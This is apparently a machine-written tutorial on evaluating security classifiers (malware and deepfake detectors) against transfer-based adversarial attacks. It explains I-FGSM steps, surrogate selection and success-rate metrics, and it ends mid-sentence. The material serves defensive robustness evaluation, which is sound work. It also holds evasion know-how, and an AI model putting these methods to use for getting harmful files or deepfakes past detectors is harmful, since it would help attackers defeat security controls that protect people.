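# Designing and judging transfer-based black-box robustness evaluations for security classifiers

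## What a transfer evaluation measures

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Malware detectors do this for program files, intrusion detectors for network traffic, and deepfake detectors for photographs and videos. Attackers may alter harmful inputs to get them past the classifier, so its operators need to know how accurate it is on altered inputs as well as on ordinary test data. A transfer evaluation estimates accuracy on altered inputs when the attacker has no access to the classifier's internals. The evaluator uses other models to build altered harmful inputs, sends them to the classifier, and counts how many it classifies as harmless.

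An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true class is the same as before. In the notation of *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, an attack adds a change $\delta$ to an input $x$ whose true label is $c(x)$. The attack succeeds against a classifier $f$ if $f(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$ and the size of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. For images, "size" usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attack raise or lower each value by at most 8. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a change of this size as almost imperceptible.

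Much of the literature separates untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label. Most security classifiers have only two labels, so for them the distinction disappears, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out.

The classifier under evaluation is the target model (many papers say "victim"). Attacks on it differ in what they need:

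- A white-box attack uses the target's own architecture and parameters.
- A query attack submits an input to the target, reads the answer, adjusts the input and tries again, often many times.
- A transfer attack uses neither. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, which they hold in full, and sends the finished product to the target in the hope that it works there too.

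Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants to evade a victim's classifier but cannot submit trial files to it. Such an attacker can rely on little except transfer, though their knowledge of the target's design and training data can vary a lot.

### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both adversarial examples and their transfer. Working mainly with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they searched for very small changes that made one model fail, then tested the changed images on other models. One small neural network made no errors on the clean training images but misclassified 35.9% of them after the researchers added changes computed against a simple linear classifier. Random noise of the same average size caused no errors in that network, so the direction of the change mattered,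 not just its size. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks that shared no training images.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended this beyond neural networks. They trained five kinds of model on MNIST, including a decision tree and a support vector machine, and tested each one on the adversarial examples from the others. The neural network's error rate ranged from 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on which model the examples came from. The comparison was not quite even, because they could not tune the decision-tree attack to the same strength. Its changes averaged 1.05% in size, compared with 11.5% for those computed on the neural network, the support vector machine and logistic regression. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, with misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. For these they trained their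 surrogate on the target's answers to 800 queries, so these attacks were a hybrid of query and transfer attack.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) extended the study of transfer to large models in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another, the second network classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. They also got adversarial images past Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and label set they did not know. However, their changes to the images were large, with a root-mean-square difference of around 23 on the 0–255 scale, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. Their rates are therefore a poor basis for judging evaluations with today's tighter budgets.

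### An iterative gradient attack, step by step

Most transfer attacks on images build on the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Suppose an attacker wants a deepfake detector to classify a manipulated photograph as authentic. The attacker has a surrogate detector $f_s$ and proceeds as follows.

1. Run the photograph through the surrogate and compute the loss, a number that is small when the surrogate gives the correct label ("manipulated") with confidence and large when it does not.
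2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives one number per pixel value, and its sign shows whether raising that value would push the loss up or down.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result. Any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the original photograph goes back to the limit, and any value outside the valid range goes back inside it.
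5. Repeat from step 1 with the altered image, for a set number of rounds. Then send the final image to the target.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write one round as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_k), y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ the true label and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ the clipping. The formula keeps only the sign of the gradient because the budget caps each pixel value separately. If the loss behaved like a straight line near the image, the largest increase available under such a cap would come from moving every value as far as the cap allows, including the values with small gradients. The loss is not a straight line, which is why the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

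Li and colleagues use 100 rounds with a step of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. A pixel value that starts at 120 can reach 128 after eight rounds in the same direction. A ninth step takes it to 129, but clipping returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also very common in this literature, differs mainly in that it starts from a random point within the budget instead of the unaltered image. Li and colleagues found the two methods about equally good for transfer, with PGD slightly worse in most cases.

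The target is used only in the last step. The procedure aims only at the surrogate's decision boundary, so the attack works to the extent that the two models' boundaries lie close together near the image.

### The attack success rate

The standard result of a transfer evaluation is the attack success rate. For a surrogate $s$ and a target $t$, let $C_t$ be the set of inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack. Then

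$$\mathrm{ASR}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{inputs in } C_t \text{ that the target misclassifies after the attack}}{\text{all inputs in } C_t}$$

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) use this definition in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They attack only manipulated images, so a detector counts as correct when its score reaches its operating threshold (the score at which it raises an alarm), and an attack succeeds when it pulls the score below that threshold.

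The denominator excludes inputs that the target got wrong before the attack, because the attack did not cause those errors. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 manipulated images, detector A catches 980 before the attack and detector B catches 700. The attack then gets 98 more images past A and 70 more past B, so its success rate is 10% against both. If the evaluator instead divided all misses by all images, and the earlier misses stayed misses, the rate would be 11.8% for A and 37% for B. B would look far more vulnerable to the attack because it missed more images before the attack.

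In early MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, one linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the images that carried changes computed on another linear classifier. It also misclassified 21.2% of the clean training images, so the attack may have added almost nothing, even though the 22.7% figure alone looks like moderate transfer.

Conditioning on $C_t$ also has a drawback, because each target gets a slightly different test set, and a weak detector's set probably contains mostly easy images. Some benchmarks avoid this by using only images that every model classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues chose 100 such images, and Li and colleagues chose 5,000. All targets are then tested on the same inputs, but the set leaves out any image that even one model misclassifies, and adding another model can shrink it further. Either choice seems defensible as long as the evaluator also reports accuracy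 before the attack.

Some papers use other denominators, which changes what the rate measures. Wang and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that counts only the examples that already fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools its surrogate on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and the target on 60 of those 100, its fooling rate is 60% even if the other 900 attempts failed. That may be the right measure for studying transfer itself, but it is badly misleading for an operator who wants to know what share of harmful inputs would get through.

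### Three explanations of a low rate

Suppose an evaluator tests a malware detector on 1,000 malicious files that it normally catches. Adversarial versions built on surrogate A get 50 of the files past it (5%). With the same attack and budget, versions built on surrogate B get 400 past it (40%). The detector is the same in both runs, so its robustness cannot explain the difference. An evaluator who had only surrogate A would have reported 5%, and a reader could easily have concluded that the detector was robust.

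A low success rate can mean that the target is robust, the surrogate is unsuitable, the attack is weak, or some combination of these. The rate alone does not distinguish between them. Suya and colleagues make a similar point from the attacker's side, arguing that success depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target and how well the attack finds examples that generalise beyond the surrogate.

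Unsuitable surrogates are easy to find in published data. Li and colleagues ran one attack from two surrogates, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network, the older design for image models) and ViT-B (a vision transformer, a newer one). They report the accuracy that remains after the attack. Since every target classified every image correctly beforehand, subtracting from 100% gives the success rate:

| Target | Success rate from ResNet-50 | Success rate from ViT-B |
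|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| Inception v3 (convolutional) | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| BEiT-B (transformer) | 63.2% | 84.4% |

Neither surrogate is better on every target. Averaged over the nine targets that each one attacked, their results are close, at 68.0% and 71.2%, but they differ by more than 20 percentage points on every target in the table. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, says that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data "relies somewhat on luck". The same is true of an evaluator who picks one surrogate without checking others.

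A weak attack can change the result even more. Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Li and colleagues found that plain I-FGSM left their target models with an average accuracy of 87.79%, a success rate of about 12%. With the same surrogate, a version that also shifts, resizes and otherwise disturbs the image in each round, and uses a better optimiser, lowered accuracy to 35.70%, a success rate of about 64%. Wang and colleagues found a wider gap on a single pair of models, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a vision transformer target and a budget of 16/255. I-FGSM had a success rate of 7.5%, compared with 90.6% for the strongest input-transformation attack they tested. Both rates are calculated over the same images, including any the target would have misclassified without the attack, so those errors cannot explain the gap.

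An attack's success on its own surrogate does not show how well it will transfer. In the same experiments, I-FGSM fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of images but the transformer on only 7.5%. The single-step version of the attack fooled the surrogate less often (49.2%) and the transformer more often (11.9%). Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that the attack fits its changes to peculiarities of the surrogate that other models do not share. Years earlier, Liu and colleagues had similarly found that examples with very small distortions reliably fooled the model they came from but transferred poorly to others.

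Low transfer success rates have been weak evidence of robustness in deepfake detectors. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors and attacked each one using each of the others as a surrogate. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for the other. They also computed a worst-case rate, which counts an image as lost if either attack from any eligible surrogate gets it past the target. The mean worst-case rate was 64.48%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's exact architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images.

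To separate the explanations, an evaluator has to vary one thing at a time, first swapping the surrogate while keeping the attack, then strengthening the attack while keeping the surrogate. If the rate rises in either case, the original rate was due more to the test than to the target. If it stays near 5% across a range of surrogates and strong attacks, robustness is the more plausible explanation, although an untried surrogate could still produce a higher rate. A high rate is much easier to interpret. Each of the 400 files that got past the malware detector is a working attack, regardless of the results from the other surrogate.

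## Stating what the attacker knows and can do

An evaluator who chooses the surrogates first and describes the attacker afterwards can justify almost any result. If attacks built on one surrogate succeed far more often than attacks built on another, the evaluator can easily argue that a real attacker would never have had the better surrogate. It is safer to describe the attacker before choosing any model, and then use only surrogates that fit the description.

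### The four axes

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by what the attacker has. They use four axes:

- Query access. Some attackers can query the target, though rate limits, fees or the fear of detection may restrict them. Others cannot query it at all.
- Detail of the answers. The target may return only a label, confidence scores for its top few labels ("top-k"), or scores for every label.
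- Quality of the attacker's data. This is its overlap with the target's training data, in inputs or labels, and it can be absent, partial or complete. The comparison is between distributions, so fresh samples from the same distribution count as complete overlap even if the attacker holds none of the actual training files.
- Quantity of the attacker's data. The question is whether the attacker has enough to train a useful surrogate. There is no fixed number, but one possible test is whether the surrogate's accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the target's.

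Pretrained models form a sub-axis. An attacker with no data can still download a model that someone else trained. In that case, Suya and colleagues set the quantity of data to zero and judge its quality by the data the model was trained on. An attacker who downloads a public malware classifier trained on files much like the target's therefore benefits from high-quality data without having any of it.

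The second axis is simpler for most security classifiers. If a detector has two labels and their scores sum to one, either score determines the other, so the only distinction is whether the attacker sees a score or just a label.

The axes leave out what the attacker knows about the target's architecture and defences, and an evaluator should add both. Knowledge of the defence can change the conclusion of an evaluation. *TransferBreaker* (2026) proposes a defence for speech recognition systems and measures it by word error rate, where lower is better for the defender. Against an attacker who had only the base model and no knowledge specific to the target, the average error rate was 27.8, compared with 42.8 for a standard defence. Against adaptive attackers, who knew the defence procedure and used it to train their surrogates, the figures were 43.1 and 45.0, so the new defence's lead shrank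 from 15 points to about 2.

### What the survey found

Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks published up to 2023 and sorted them into a table with 24 cells, based on three levels of data quality, two of data quantity and four kinds of access (no queries, or queries answered with a label, top-k scores or full scores). Half of the cells are empty. Only one attack was designed for top-k scores, although many commercial services return them. No attack they reviewed combined ample data with no overlap or partial overlap, for any kind of query access.

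Six of the cells describe attackers who cannot query the target, which makes them the most relevant to transfer evaluation:

| Overlap with the target's data | Little or no data of the attacker's own | Enough data to train a good surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | One attack without a pretrained model, several with one | No attacks |
| Partial | A few attacks, all with pretrained models | No attacks |
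| Complete | The most studied setting | Many attacks |

Suya and colleagues think the neglected combination of ample data and limited overlap may be the most relevant in practice. Attackers can collect large amounts of roughly similar data from the internet, but they can rarely sample from the distribution behind a private training set.

The gap is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, trained surrogates on data that overlapped only partly with the target's. The survey lists their work under pretrained surrogates, apparently because the attack itself needs only the finished surrogate. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) studied an attacker who uses face images to attack bird-species classifiers. That attacker has as few as 1,000 images, but also has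 pretrained models and access to the target, so the work does not fill the table's empty cells either.

### Why complete overlap is doubtful

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 published attacks and marks nearly all of them as tested on surrogates and targets that shared training data and labels. Convenience probably explains much of this, since many standard public image models were trained on ImageNet, and any two of these overlap completely.

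The assumption also appears in security research. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or parameters and can't query it, but its main surrogate was trained on the same data partition as the targets. That is reasonable if the real target was also trained on a public benchmark, but much less so if an operator trained it on traffic from its own network.

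Richards and colleagues argue that outsiders probably know less about a company's data than about its type of model, because many companies discuss their models in public but few release their labelled data. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a classifier to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs has a motive to fool the classifier and could collect photographs to train a surrogate. But they could not query the hospital's system and would not know which of the many medical definitions of pain it used.

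### What happens without it

Richards and colleagues measured the effect of overlap directly. They gave surrogate and target the same architecture and trained each on half of a dataset, so that they could vary the share of common training images from 0% to 100% without changing the amount of data. They also varied how many classes the two models had in common. Then they ran PGD for 1,000 steps on the surrogate and recorded how far the target's accuracy fell. The correlations between attack success and each kind of overlap were:

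| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared training images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Attacks succeeded more often with more shared data on three of the four datasets, but less often on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues had no theory to explain the reversals. On the two larger datasets, results also varied more between runs when the models had fewer classes in common, so an attacker with little overlap would find the outcome harder to predict.

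A "masked" version of PGD, which hides randomly chosen classes of the surrogate while it computes the change to the image, removed most of the effect of class overlap. With that attack, success rose steadily with the share of common data. The method is of little use against a detector with two labels, because hiding one leaves only the other.

Their test also probably understates the handicap of an outside attacker who collects data elsewhere. When the surrogate and target shared every class but no images, both were trained on random halves of one dataset, which counts as complete overlap under the survey's definition.

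Jalwana and colleagues collected their own training data by downloading about 2 million images from services such as Flickr and Google. They trained surrogates on small sets of classes and attacked standard ImageNet models. Their attack trains a generator, a network that produces changes meant to work on many images at once. With three groups of three or four surrogates, the targets' accuracy fell by 53.9, 57.1 and 58.1 percentage points. When the surrogates were ImageNet models, which shared the targets' data and classes, the same three combinations of architectures produced drops of 57.8, 67.5 and 71.9 points.

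They conclude that prior knowledge of the target inflates transfer scores. The direction is plausible, but the comparison switches the surrogates from downloaded images to ImageNet and also from about 25 classes to 1,000. The number of classes matters a lot on its own. With one group of three surrogates and no shared data, going from 2 classes to 24 increased the drop from 33.6 to 53.9 points. That 20.3-point increase is larger than any of the gaps attributed to prior knowledge.

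Results on two-class models are closer to the security case. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe eight attackers, defined by whether the surrogate and target match in data source, architecture and class balance (the proportion of each class in the training set). They trained 72 models on image tasks such as telling cats from dogs, using one dataset from Bing and another from Google. Mismatches on all three points reduced attack success, and most attacks almost failed when the architectures differed.

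Class balance may matter a great deal in security, where harmful training examples are often scarce. In one task, Alecci and colleagues found that when the rarer class made up 20% of the target's training set, images from that class were easy to disguise regardless of the balance of the surrogate's data, while images from the common class were very hard to disguise. An attacker who wants to pass off a rare harmful file as a common harmless one is working in the easier direction.

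Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same scheme to five deepfake detectors. PGD attacks transferred between different detectors with a success rate of 89.8% on FaceForensics++, a public collection of manipulated face videos, and 66.7% on another collection, Celeb-DF-V2. They take this as a sign that attackers do not need the defender's data distribution, but every surrogate and target was trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images changed. Even when a single detector served as both surrogate and target, the rate fell from 99.6% to 65.1% on the new images, so the drop does not measure what an attacker loses by having different training data.

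Shared data usually seems to help the attacker, but the effect varies too much for an evaluator to run a same-data test and subtract a standard correction. The evaluator therefore has to train the surrogates on data that the attacker could get.

### One attempt, several attempts, or feedback

The description should also say what happens when an attack fails. Three attackers are worth separating:

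- A one-shot attacker sends a single adversarial example and has no second chance.
- A retrying attacker prepares a batch of examples in advance and sends them one by one, seeing only whether each one worked.
- A refining attacker uses the target's answers to improve the next example or the surrogate.

Transfer evaluation covers the one-shot and retrying attackers. Richards and colleagues assume a one-shot attacker, because a failed attempt could alert the defender. Such an attacker needs to be confident of success before starting, but *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found very few starting images whose adversarial versions had an average expected transfer rate of 0.8 or higher, and concluded that it is difficult to predict whether a particular example will transfer.

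The retrying attacker is a borderline case. On Suya and colleagues' axes, this attacker has query access and receives labels. However, the attacker completes the batch before the first attempt and uses the labels only to decide when to stop. An evaluator can therefore simulate the attack with surrogates alone, but needs a different summary figure than for the one-shot attack.

Attackers who use the target's feedback to refine their attacks need a separate evaluation. They include anyone who trains a surrogate to copy the target's outputs, which, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lets an attacker raise the success rate by putting in more effort. In one test by Suya and colleagues, a pure query attack reached 100% success with an average of 2,317 queries per image. Trying examples built on four surrogates first, and using the query attack only on the failures, also reached 100%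 but needed an average of only 117 queries. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can resist an attacker who combines the two methods.

Evaluators can also become refining attackers by accident. If they try ten attack settings on the target and report the best, they have used its outputs to tune the attack. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, object to this practice and tune their own attack by testing it against altered versions of the surrogate. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, explicitly rules out using the target to optimise the attack, adjust its settings or choose the final example. The researchers evaluate the target only once, at the end.

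### From a description to a list of surrogates

Suppose a bank uses a deepfake detector to check new customers' photographs. The bank built the detector by fine-tuning a public image model on FaceForensics++ and 200,000 private customer photographs. Its security team describes the attacker as "an outsider who can download public models but not our training data".

The sentence is a good start but leaves most of the axes open, so the team fills them in. The outsider cannot test images privately. They can apply for an account up to five times and learn only whether each application passed, which makes them a retrying attacker with a batch of five. They can collect enough public face images to train a surrogate, and their data partly overlaps with the bank's because FaceForensics++ is public. They do not know the detector's architecture but may guess it.

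These answers lead to four rules:

1. Any model that the public can download on the date of the evaluation is eligible, however similar it is to the target.
2. A model that the team trains itself is eligible if an outsider could have obtained all of its training data.
3. A model that is not public is ineligible if it learned from the private photographs or from the target's answers.
4. The team fixes the attack settings and the batch of five without consulting the target. If it needs something to tune against, it sets aside one of the surrogates.

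Applied to some likely candidates, the rules give:

| Candidate surrogate | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public detector trained on FaceForensics++ | Yes | Anyone can download it |
| Public detector with undisclosed training data | Yes | Anyone can download it, but the overlap is unknown |
| The public image model that the bank started from | Yes, once the team adds a detection layer trained on public data | An outsider could do the same |
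| New detector with the target's architecture, trained on public data | Yes | An outsider could guess the architecture |
| Last year's version of the bank's detector | No | It learned from private photographs |
| Copy trained on the target's scores | No | It needs answers that the outsider never sees |

A model's eligibility depends on whether the attacker can access it, so similarity to the target alone does not exclude it. If the bank had released last year's detector, it would be eligible even though it was trained on private photographs.

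The hardest case is probably the new detector with the target's architecture. Richards and colleagues allow a matching architecture because so many developers reuse the same few networks. Mamede and colleagues excluded such detectors from their worst-case rate, but they also use a broader rule that admits every detector except the target, $\mathcal{S}_t = \mathcal{M} \setminus \{t\}$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the full set of detectors and $t$ the target. The bank started from a popular public model, so the broader rule suits it better. Mamede and colleagues accept partial data overlap because an attacker can reproduce the public part of a mixed training set without having the private part, and that reason applies here too.

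Components shared by the surrogate and the target need the same check. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) deliberately gives the two models some identical parts to test whether the remaining part causes attacks to transfer. This is a sensible way to isolate a cause, but in the bank's evaluation, a surrogate containing a private component of the detector would give the outsider something they could not have.

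The team can still use last year's version to attack the detector, provided it reports the result separately, as an estimate of how well an insider or someone who has stolen the data would do. *TransferBreaker* similarly compares a surrogate trained on the target's own data with one trained on public speech recordings.

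## Choosing which surrogate models to include

The bank's rules still allow a long list of surrogate models, because an outsider could download many image classifiers and train more. The team can use only some of them, and its choice can change the result substantially.

Li and colleagues measured this with ten ImageNet models, using each in turn as the surrogate to attack the other nine with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the average success rate for plain I-FGSM and for the stronger version described earlier.

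| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 9.7% | 67.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.7% | 66.4% |
| BEiT-B | 10.4% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| DeiT-B | 9.7% | 63.4% |
| Swin-B | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 5.6% | 53.4% |
| VGG-19 | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 4.5% | 47.0% |
| Inception v3 | 6.3% | 41.4% |

Under the stronger attack, the targets' average accuracy was 32.74% with ViT-B as the surrogate and 58.62% with Inception v3, a gap of 26 percentage points for the same attack and budget. The sets of targets differ slightly because no surrogate is its own target, but swapping one target in nine can change an average by at most 11 points.

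The ranking of surrogates also depends on the attack. ResNet-50 was the best surrogate for I-FGSM, while ViT-B only tied for fourth. An evaluator who screens candidates with a quick, weak attack may therefore discard those that would do best under a strong one. Choosing the newer design isn't reliable either, since EfficientNetV2-M is newer than ResNet-50 but did worse under both attacks.

Some attacks are much more sensitive than others to the choice of surrogate. LinBP, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network, had an average success rate of 81.2% when combined with the stronger attack and with ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate. With EfficientNetV2-M, the rate was 9.9%, although both surrogates are convolutional networks.

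### Why surrogates differ

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive an approximate formula for how much damage a transferred example does. Let $\nabla\hat{\ell}$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the target's loss. Suppose that the budget $\epsilon$ caps the Euclidean length of the change, and that both losses behave like straight lines near the input. The best change for the surrogate then has length $\epsilon$ and points along $\nabla\hat{\ell}$. The same change raises the target's loss by

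$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat{\ell}\rVert_2} = \epsilon \cdot S \cdot R$$

where

$$S = \lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat{\ell}\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2}.$$

$S$ is the size of the target's input gradient, or how sharply its loss changes with small changes to the input, and doesn't depend on the surrogate. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the target's and surrogate's gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

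For example, if $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the target has $S = 4$, a white-box attacker ($R = 1$) raises the loss by 2. A surrogate with $R = 0.4$ raises it by 0.8, and one with $R = 0.1$ by only 0.2. But a surrogate with $R = 0.8$ would also raise the loss by only 0.2 on a much less sensitive target with $S = 0.5$. A small increase in loss can therefore come from either a robust target or a badly aligned surrogate.

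When the budget caps each pixel value separately, as in I-FGSM, $S$ becomes the sum of the absolute gradient values. Changing a pixel value then helps the attack if the two gradients have the same sign there and hurts it if they don't, in proportion to the size of the target's gradient there. With either type of budget, the formula is reliable only for small changes or for models whose loss curves gently.

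Demontis and colleagues add a quantity for the surrogate alone, the variability of its loss:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\{\hat{\ell}^{\,2}\} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\{\hat{\ell}\}^2$$

Attacks are less likely to transfer from a surrogate whose loss at a given input has high variance when the attacker retrains it on different samples $\mathcal{D}$ from the same distribution. An attack that climbs to a peak in such a loss has probably found one specific to that training run, which the target is unlikely to share.

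They tested these ideas on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained high-complexity and low-complexity versions of six kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regression, small neural networks and random forests. A high-complexity model has more freedom to fit its training data, and they reduced that freedom mainly through regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images.

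For every type of classifier tested that allowed gradient-based attacks, the low-complexity version was the better surrogate on average, and the differences were statistically significant. The low-complexity versions also had lower loss variability. Attacks tended to come closer to white-box strength when alignment was higher. The resulting advice to a black-box attacker is to use strongly regularised surrogates.

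The same pattern appeared on Drebin, a collection of Android apps that includes about 5,000 malicious ones, where the attack could only add features to an app. This makes the advice more relevant to security than a digits experiment alone would. However, the models were small, and "complexity" has a clear meaning only within one learning algorithm. In the digits experiment, high-complexity logistic regression had the largest input gradients but was not the most vulnerable classifier. Comparisons of $V$ have the same limit, so neither quantity is enough to determine whether ViT-B or ResNet-50 is the better surrogate.

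Alignment does allow comparisons across algorithms, but computing it requires the target's gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have these, but an evaluator often does and can compute alignment as a diagnostic after the attacks are finished. If every surrogate in the pool is almost unaligned with the target, a low success rate is poor evidence that the target is robust.

### Architecture families

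Surrogates from the target's own family are usually the most dangerous. Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, tested this for ensemble attacks, which build each adversarial example on several surrogates at once. Many of these attacks also use queries, in two alternating steps:

1. Find a change to the input that fools a weighted mixture of the surrogates.
2. Send the result to the target, use the answer to adjust the weights, and return to step 1.

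The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 target models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attacks had a high success rate when the surrogates came from the target's family (the homogeneous scenario) and a much lower one when they came from other families (the heterogeneous scenario). Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the gains claimed for ensemble attacks came from using surrogates that resembled the target, not from better algorithms.

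They also compared the attacks with a plain average that weights every surrogate equally, and found that adjusting the weights brought little or no benefit. Using queries only to check whether an example had worked was better than using them to refine the mixture. In terms of the bank's evaluation, the retrying attacker did at least as well as this kind of refining attacker. This doesn't contradict the earlier result from Suya and colleagues, because their query attack kept changing the image itself and not just the surrogates' weights.

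If an outsider could plausibly guess the target's architecture, a surrogate pool with no models from that architecture family will probably understate the risk. Using only models from that family will probably overstate it, because this assumes the attacker always guesses correctly. The evaluator needs surrogates from both inside and outside the family and should be able to report results for each group separately.

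Among the outside families, transformers seem promising for images. Li and colleagues found that transfer was easier from a transformer to convolutional networks than in the other direction. However, they base this on the earlier comparison of ViT-B and ResNet-50, which covers only one surrogate of each kind. Swin-B, another transformer, was a mediocre surrogate in the table above.

Random forests and other tree-based models can't serve as surrogates for an ordinary gradient attack, but they can still be targets. Demontis and colleagues attacked forests with examples built on other kinds of model. On digits, small changes were enough. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack got past it by raising the value from 0 to 0.028. The same approach worked much less well on Drebin, because the attack could add at most 30 features and so was unlikely to affect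 every tree in the forest. Good transfer from a neural surrogate to a forest on images may therefore be weak evidence of the surrogate's value against a forest that classifies malware.

### Pretraining, training method and training data

Two surrogates with the same architecture can behave quite differently. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently. Under the stronger attack in the first table, their average success rates ranged only from 63.4% to 67.3%. When Li and colleagues added a technique made for vision transformers, the rates spread out to 64.1% for ViT-B, 75.3% for BEiT-B and 81.4% for DeiT-B. A pool that contained only ViT-B would have missed most of that increase, even though it included a vision transformer.

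An attacker can also retrain a surrogate specifically to make its attacks transfer. Li and colleagues compared several versions of ResNet-50:

| ResNet-50 surrogate | I-FGSM | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training (RFA) | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning that pushes adversarial examples away from normal data (DRA) | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| Fine-tuning at a high learning rate, keeping several snapshots (LGV) | 25.2% | 68.2% |
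| Bayesian fine-tuning (MoreBayesian) | 36.6% | 72.9% |

With the stronger attack, retraining alone moved the rate from 48.9% to 72.9%, almost as wide a range as across ten architectures. LGV's success fits Demontis and colleagues' explanation, because an attack built on several snapshots depends less on the quirks of any one. These rates may be a little higher than a true outsider would achieve, because Li and colleagues tuned the methods on separate images but with the same collection of models.

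Most published comparisons contain less information about training data. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has a surrogate trained on the target's dataset, so their benchmark can't measure the effect of using different data. The earlier results from Richards and colleagues and from Jalwana and colleagues suggest that different data usually make the attack less successful, but by an unpredictable amount. It therefore makes sense to include surrogates trained on data from more than one source, even if they have the same architecture.

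A surrogate may not need much data. In the digits experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained some surrogates on only 20% of their training data, or 1,180 images. Attacks from the low-complexity ones transferred about as well as attacks from the same models trained on all of it. Telling an 8 from a 9 is much easier than recognising a deepfake, so the number of images needed won't carry over, but the result is still a reason not to exclude a simple surrogate just because its training set is small.

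### Standard or adversarially trained surrogates

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Models trained this way resist direct attacks better. Results conflict on whether they make better surrogates, most clearly when the target has had only standard training.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, find that adversarially trained surrogates produce stronger attacks than standard ones, against both standard and adversarially trained targets. They used four architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack was momentum integrated gradient, which accumulates gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000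 attacked ImageNet images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

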